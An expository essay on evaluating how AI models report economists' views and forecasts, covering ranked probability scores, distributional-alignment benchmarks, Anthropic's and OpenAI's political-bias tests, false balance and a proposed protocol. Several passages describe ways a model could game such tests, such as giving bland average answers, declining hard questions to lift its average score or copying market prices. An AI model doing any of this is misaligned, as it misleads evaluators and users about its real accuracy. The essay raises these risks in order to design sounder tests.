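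*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the score as the Brier score applied to running totals, which makes it sensitive to the order of the categories. Answer B put five points too many on "strongly agree", next to the correct category. Putting them on "strongly disagree" instead would have made its score 0.0075, three times as bad. A Brier score that compared the categories one by one would treat the two mistakes alike. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) notes that this matters in medicine, where calling a healthy patient severely ill is worse than calling them slightly ill.

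Forecasters normally use the ranked probability score to compare a forecast with a single outcome. If we scored each answer against every panellist's vote separately, the average would be 0.900 for answer A, 0.5775 for answer B and 0.575 for a perfect report of the panel's votes. No answer can get a lower average than the perfect report, and subtracting 0.575 from the averages for A and B gives the scores above. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013) recommends this kind of distance for comparing distributions of numbers, and warns that some popular alternatives don't reward accuracy in the same way.

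Treating "economists agree" as a claim that all of them do may seem harsh. If readers instead take it to mean that 60 per cent agree, 20 per cent strongly agree, 15 per cent are uncertain and 5 per cent disagree, the score improves to 0.1425, which is still far worse than answer B's. The score depends on how someone converts the sentence into numbers, and readers are the best people to ask what numbers it suggests.

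### Scoring a model against a panel

A developer could average this score over many polls. That would reward a model for reporting the spread of views accurately and penalise it heavily for naming only the most common answer.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how heavily a score can penalize an answer that names only the most common view. The researchers asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women had answered surveys on politics, culture and books. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute gaps between predicted and actual shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The best model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, scored 0.226 when it wrote out percentages. Giving every option the same share, which takes no knowledge of the group, scored 0.363. Putting everything on the option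 that people had in fact chosen most often scored 0.712, about twice the error of equal shares.

Such a test is therefore easy to game with a bland answer. A model that always gave the average split of economists' votes in Gürdal and Torul's data would score 0.013 on the invented minimum-wage poll. On New York's building rules, where nearly everyone agreed, it would score 0.21, while "economists agree" would score 0.12. The test should include settled questions as well as contested ones, and should measure how far a model improves on that average split.

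A model may also have seen the poll results in training, so the fairest test uses polls published after its training cutoff. *ClimateX* (2023) asked models how confident climate scientists were in statements from three United Nations reports. The models did better on the report published before GPT-3.5's cutoff than on the two published later, but the later reports also covered different subjects, so memory may not explain the difference. The models also overstated the scientists' confidence when it was low or medium.

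The Clark Center's panels produce only about 60 usable poll statements a year, and a panel of 41 is a small sample of economists. If its members were chosen at random, their votes would differ from the whole profession's by about 0.014 on the ranked probability score, so a difference between 0.0025 and 0.01 on one poll means very little.

Developers could train a model to do better on this test. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that such training carries over, though imperfectly, to new questions from the same domain. A better score would mean a real improvement for users as long as the test questions stayed out of the training data. Developers could also identify what kind of error remains. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) splits this type of distance into one part for a misplaced centre and another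 for a wrong spread. If a model made economists look too united, as the simulated finance chiefs did, the error would mainly be in the spread.

But a model can report a panel perfectly when the panel is wrong, as most forecasters were about inflation in early 2021.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

When a question resolves, the developer can score the model's own forecast against the outcome, as the live forecasting tests do. The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions. For a number such as inflation, the model can divide its probability among ranges, such as below 2 per cent, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and above 4, and the developer can use the ranked probability score again. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that this score penalises probability placed far from the true range more than probability placed next to it.

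Marking each forecast as right or wrong would repeat the mistake of the modal-vote test. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows that this kind of score depends only on which side of a threshold the forecast falls. A model that gave a recession a 51 per cent chance would get the same mark as one that gave it a 99 per cent chance.

Proper scoring rules are harder to game, but they differ in how they score forecasts of rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that under the Brier score, a forecast of zero does better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of a recession is 12 per cent, a model that always answers 0 per cent will score better on average than one that always answers 25 per cent. Yet the 25 per cent answer would be more useful to someone who would start saving at a 10 per cent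 risk, because it would lead them to save.

The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs. A developer could use it alongside the Brier score for recessions, perhaps with a minimum forecast of 1 per cent so that one bad answer doesn't outweigh all the others.

A model can still improve its average score by declining hard questions. The developer can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question. A model can also match a good forecaster by copying a market price, which the developer can detect by recording the price when the model answers. Causal claims have no outcome to check, so a developer can only score how well the model reports economists' views and the research.

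### Anthropic's paired prompts

A model might report economists' views accurately to a neutral user but slant them for someone with a strong opinion. Developers have mostly tested for this with paired prompts, which are written from opposite political sides and request the same kind of help.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published in November of that year, used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The tasks ranged from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

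- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers were helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledged the other side's arguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Scores for opposing perspectives were much lower, with Claude Opus 4.1 the highest at 46 per cent. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 per cent.

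Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5's judgements of even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92 per cent of the time and Opus 4.1's 94 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because most pairs passed. The six models' average pass rate was about 90 per cent, and two graders who passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Consistent graders can also share a mistake, such as passing an answer that would tell the café owner nothing. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed an answer that only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed.

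Anthropic also acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics, uses one short prompt at a time and gives somewhat different results on each run. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argued that Anthropic was adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argued that the tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reduce every issue to liberal versus conservative, define "balance" and "bias" loosely, and don't ask people to judge the answers. They also called the tests proprietary and opaque. That is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions for anyone to use.

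### OpenAI's bias evaluation

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote each topic's questions from five positions: liberal and emotionally charged, liberal but calm, neutral, conservative but calm, and conservative and charged. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

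- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without a good reason.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged questions, especially liberal ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

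OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so the share could be far higher among answers about the minimum wage. The test also left out web search, which a model would normally need to find a recent poll.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the test didn't match what OpenAI said about objectivity. The test checks for five faults, and factual error isn't one of them. A model could invent every figure in a polite, fair-sounding account of what economists think about tariffs and still score well.

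### How even-handedness can reward false balance

Suppose one user asks a model to evaluate the evidence that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and another asks the same about the reverse claim. The Clark Center panel favoured the tax by 93 per cent to 2, so an accurate model would have much more evidence to give the first user. Anthropic's grader rewards similar depth and strength of evidence in both answers, so the model could raise its score by padding the weaker case or leaving evidence out of the stronger one.

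The problem is smaller when both users ask for a persuasive essay, because they know they are getting one side. It is most serious for requests to analyse evidence, which are closest to the café owner's question. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* noted that models built to be factually accurate can look politically biased when the facts on a disputed issue support one side.

OpenAI's test partly avoids this problem, because it penalises one-sided coverage only where there are several legitimate views. But the grader, GPT-5, has to determine which views are legitimate. If it wrongly classifies carbon taxes as an issue that splits economists, it will penalise an answer that correctly reports their agreement.

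Training can build in false balance too. In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues trained a Google model to answer controversial questions neutrally, and 99 per cent of its answers passed their automatic check. They based the task on Wikipedia's neutrality policy but deliberately dropped its ranking of evidence, so that peer-reviewed studies "can be presented on equal ground with widespread moral positions". They wanted people on each side to feel that the model understood them. That aim is reasonable when the owner asks whether the state *should* raise the minimum wage, but employment studies should count for more than beliefs about fairness when the question is whether a rise would reduce employment.

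Asking people whether an answer seems neutral has a similar weakness. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models. When told to be neutral, the models gave more ambivalent answers, which people saw as more neutral. But on a question that economists have largely settled, a more ambivalent answer is less accurate.

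Small changes to a test can also produce or remove apparent bias. According to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, The Washington Post reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of answers, which the Post had limited to 30 words. A replication got a similar figure with the Post's instructions, but the figure fell to 62 per cent without the word limit and to 34 per cent without any of the instructions. It fell to 15.8 per cent when the replication also excluded questions on which either party's voters gave little support to the answer assigned to their side.

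The same post criticizes the Post for counting evidence against tariffs as left-leaning, since most Republicans cited that evidence proudly until recently. A model's political bias score on tariffs can therefore change when a party changes its policy, even if the economic evidence and the model's answer stay the same.

### Covering the range of reasonable views

Other researchers test whether an answer includes the views that people hold. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) called a model "Overton-pluralistic" if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable.

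Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, score an answer by the share of groups whose views it covers. They asked 1,208 Americans about 60 questions and grouped people who agreed with the same statements. An answer covers a group's view if its members give the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents them.

On gun control, for example, the study found six views. An answer that covered the view held by 61 per cent of people and another held by 5 per cent would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the share of people who hold it would raise the score to 0.66. Eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average without weights, and their best answers combined would have scored only 0.69.

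Scoring without weights encourages false balance, because a view held by 2 per cent of economists counts as much as one held by 93 per cent. Adding weights encourages models to report only the largest group's view, since an answer that satisfied only that group on each question would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models scored.

A model can also raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring *validity* as well, the share of the listed views that belong in the reference set. If economists hold four distinct views on a tariff and a model lists those four and four others, its coverage is 100 per cent but its validity is 50 per cent. Someone still has to choose the reference set, and for economics the reasons panellists give in their comments would be a better source than a poll of the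 public.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to look more politically slanted in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's data. With only seven models, the correlation of −0.41 could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that a vague answer can seem neutral by leaving views out.

Stray and colleagues use people's approval instead. They showed 7,434 Americans answers on 20 disputed policies. They ruled out any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, then chose the remaining answer that both sides approved of most equally. An answer with one short paragraph for each side was chosen on 60 per cent of the issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side. The few people who disliked these answers were more likely to complain of false "both-sides-ism".

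Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether people favour a carbon tax, so their method suits the owner's question about what the state should do. High approval doesn't show that readers understood the evidence. On a factual question, both sides might approve of an answer that misleads them equally.

### A proposed protocol

No single design covers all of the café owner's questions. The combination below is a proposal, though researchers have tried versions of most of its parts separately.

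The developer would start with four kinds of question, each with its own source of truth:

| Kind of question | Example | Compare the answer with | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Will unemployment be above 5 per cent in June? | The official figure | Brier score, or ranked probability score for ranges |
| Economists' views on a cause | What do economists think a higher minimum wage does to jobs? | A panel's votes, published after the training cutoff | Ranked probability score, compared with reciting the average vote |
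| Recommendation | Should my state raise its minimum wage? | A panel's votes and the reasons its members give | The same score, plus coverage and validity |
| No poll exists | What share of economists favour my city's café licence fee? | The absence of a poll | Whether the model invents a figure |

Live forecasting tests already score forecasts against official figures. Gürdal and Torul tested two models on polls conducted after the models' training cutoffs, but compared the answers only with the most common vote. A model with web search could look up a published poll, which is a useful but different skill, so the developer should test the model with and without search.

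The developer could ask each question ten times, in separate conversations and at the settings that users get. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) combines many individual replies into one distribution and compares this with asking a model for the distribution directly. Here, though, the developer should score each reply separately and then average the scores. If a panel is evenly split and a model reports 80 per cent agreement in half its replies and 20 per cent in the other half, the average reply is correct, but every user has received a wrong figure.

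The developer can also test whether the model's answer changes with the wording of the question or the side the asker takes. The owner might ask whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, whether it is a myth that it does, or why economists keep exaggerating the damage. The panel's votes are the same in each case, so the reported shares should be too. The developer can measure any difference between them with the ranked probability score, even without a poll to check against. This keeps the useful part of paired prompts without rewarding false balance, because a model that reports 93 per cent support for a carbon tax to both sides gets full marks.

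Anthropic and OpenAI have tried opposite framings, but they compared how well the model treated each side. The content of the answers may also differ, since *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) included economic questions in a related test.

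**Continuing the conversation.** After the first answer, the user objects without evidence, perhaps by mentioning an economist in the family. The model should not change the shares of expert opinion it reported. The user then supplies a newer poll with different results, and the model should update the shares. Without the newer poll, a model that never changes its answer would pass the test. Tang and Lin tried the unsupported objection in medicine, science and law.

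A developer can test whether an answer's wording matches its figures by removing the figures and asking readers what share of economists they think agree. If the answer reads "economists broadly agree" and readers guess 80 per cent when the figure removed was 50 per cent, the wording is misleading even though the number is right. Terranova and colleagues compared wording with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence in its own answers needs a separate check, such as the expected calibration error.

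A developer can score an answer by testing what readers learn from it. People read the full answer, put it away, and guess how 20 imaginary economists would divide among the five possible votes. The developer scores their guesses with the ranked probability score and compares them with guesses from people who read nothing. Koehler asked readers a similar question about 20 economists but showed them a table and quotations instead of a model's answer. The test would show what people take "economists agree" to mean, and it might show that some reports of the spread of votes contain so many figures that readers remember none of them.

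A program can extract percentages from thousands of answers, but people should check a sample of a model's judgements about viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models overestimated how many views a text contained and misread concessions, such as a sentence that grants the other side a point before rejecting it. Answers about contested economic questions contain many such sentences.

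With 40 questions of each kind, four wordings and ten repetitions, the protocol would need 6,400 first answers per model, which a developer could collect cheaply. It would also need a reader test on perhaps 20 of the questions, which would be expensive. The developer should publish separate results for each kind of question, because in a single total, good forecasts of unemployment could make up for invented polls. It should also keep some questions private and replace them as new polls appear, because the next model may otherwise have learned the answers.
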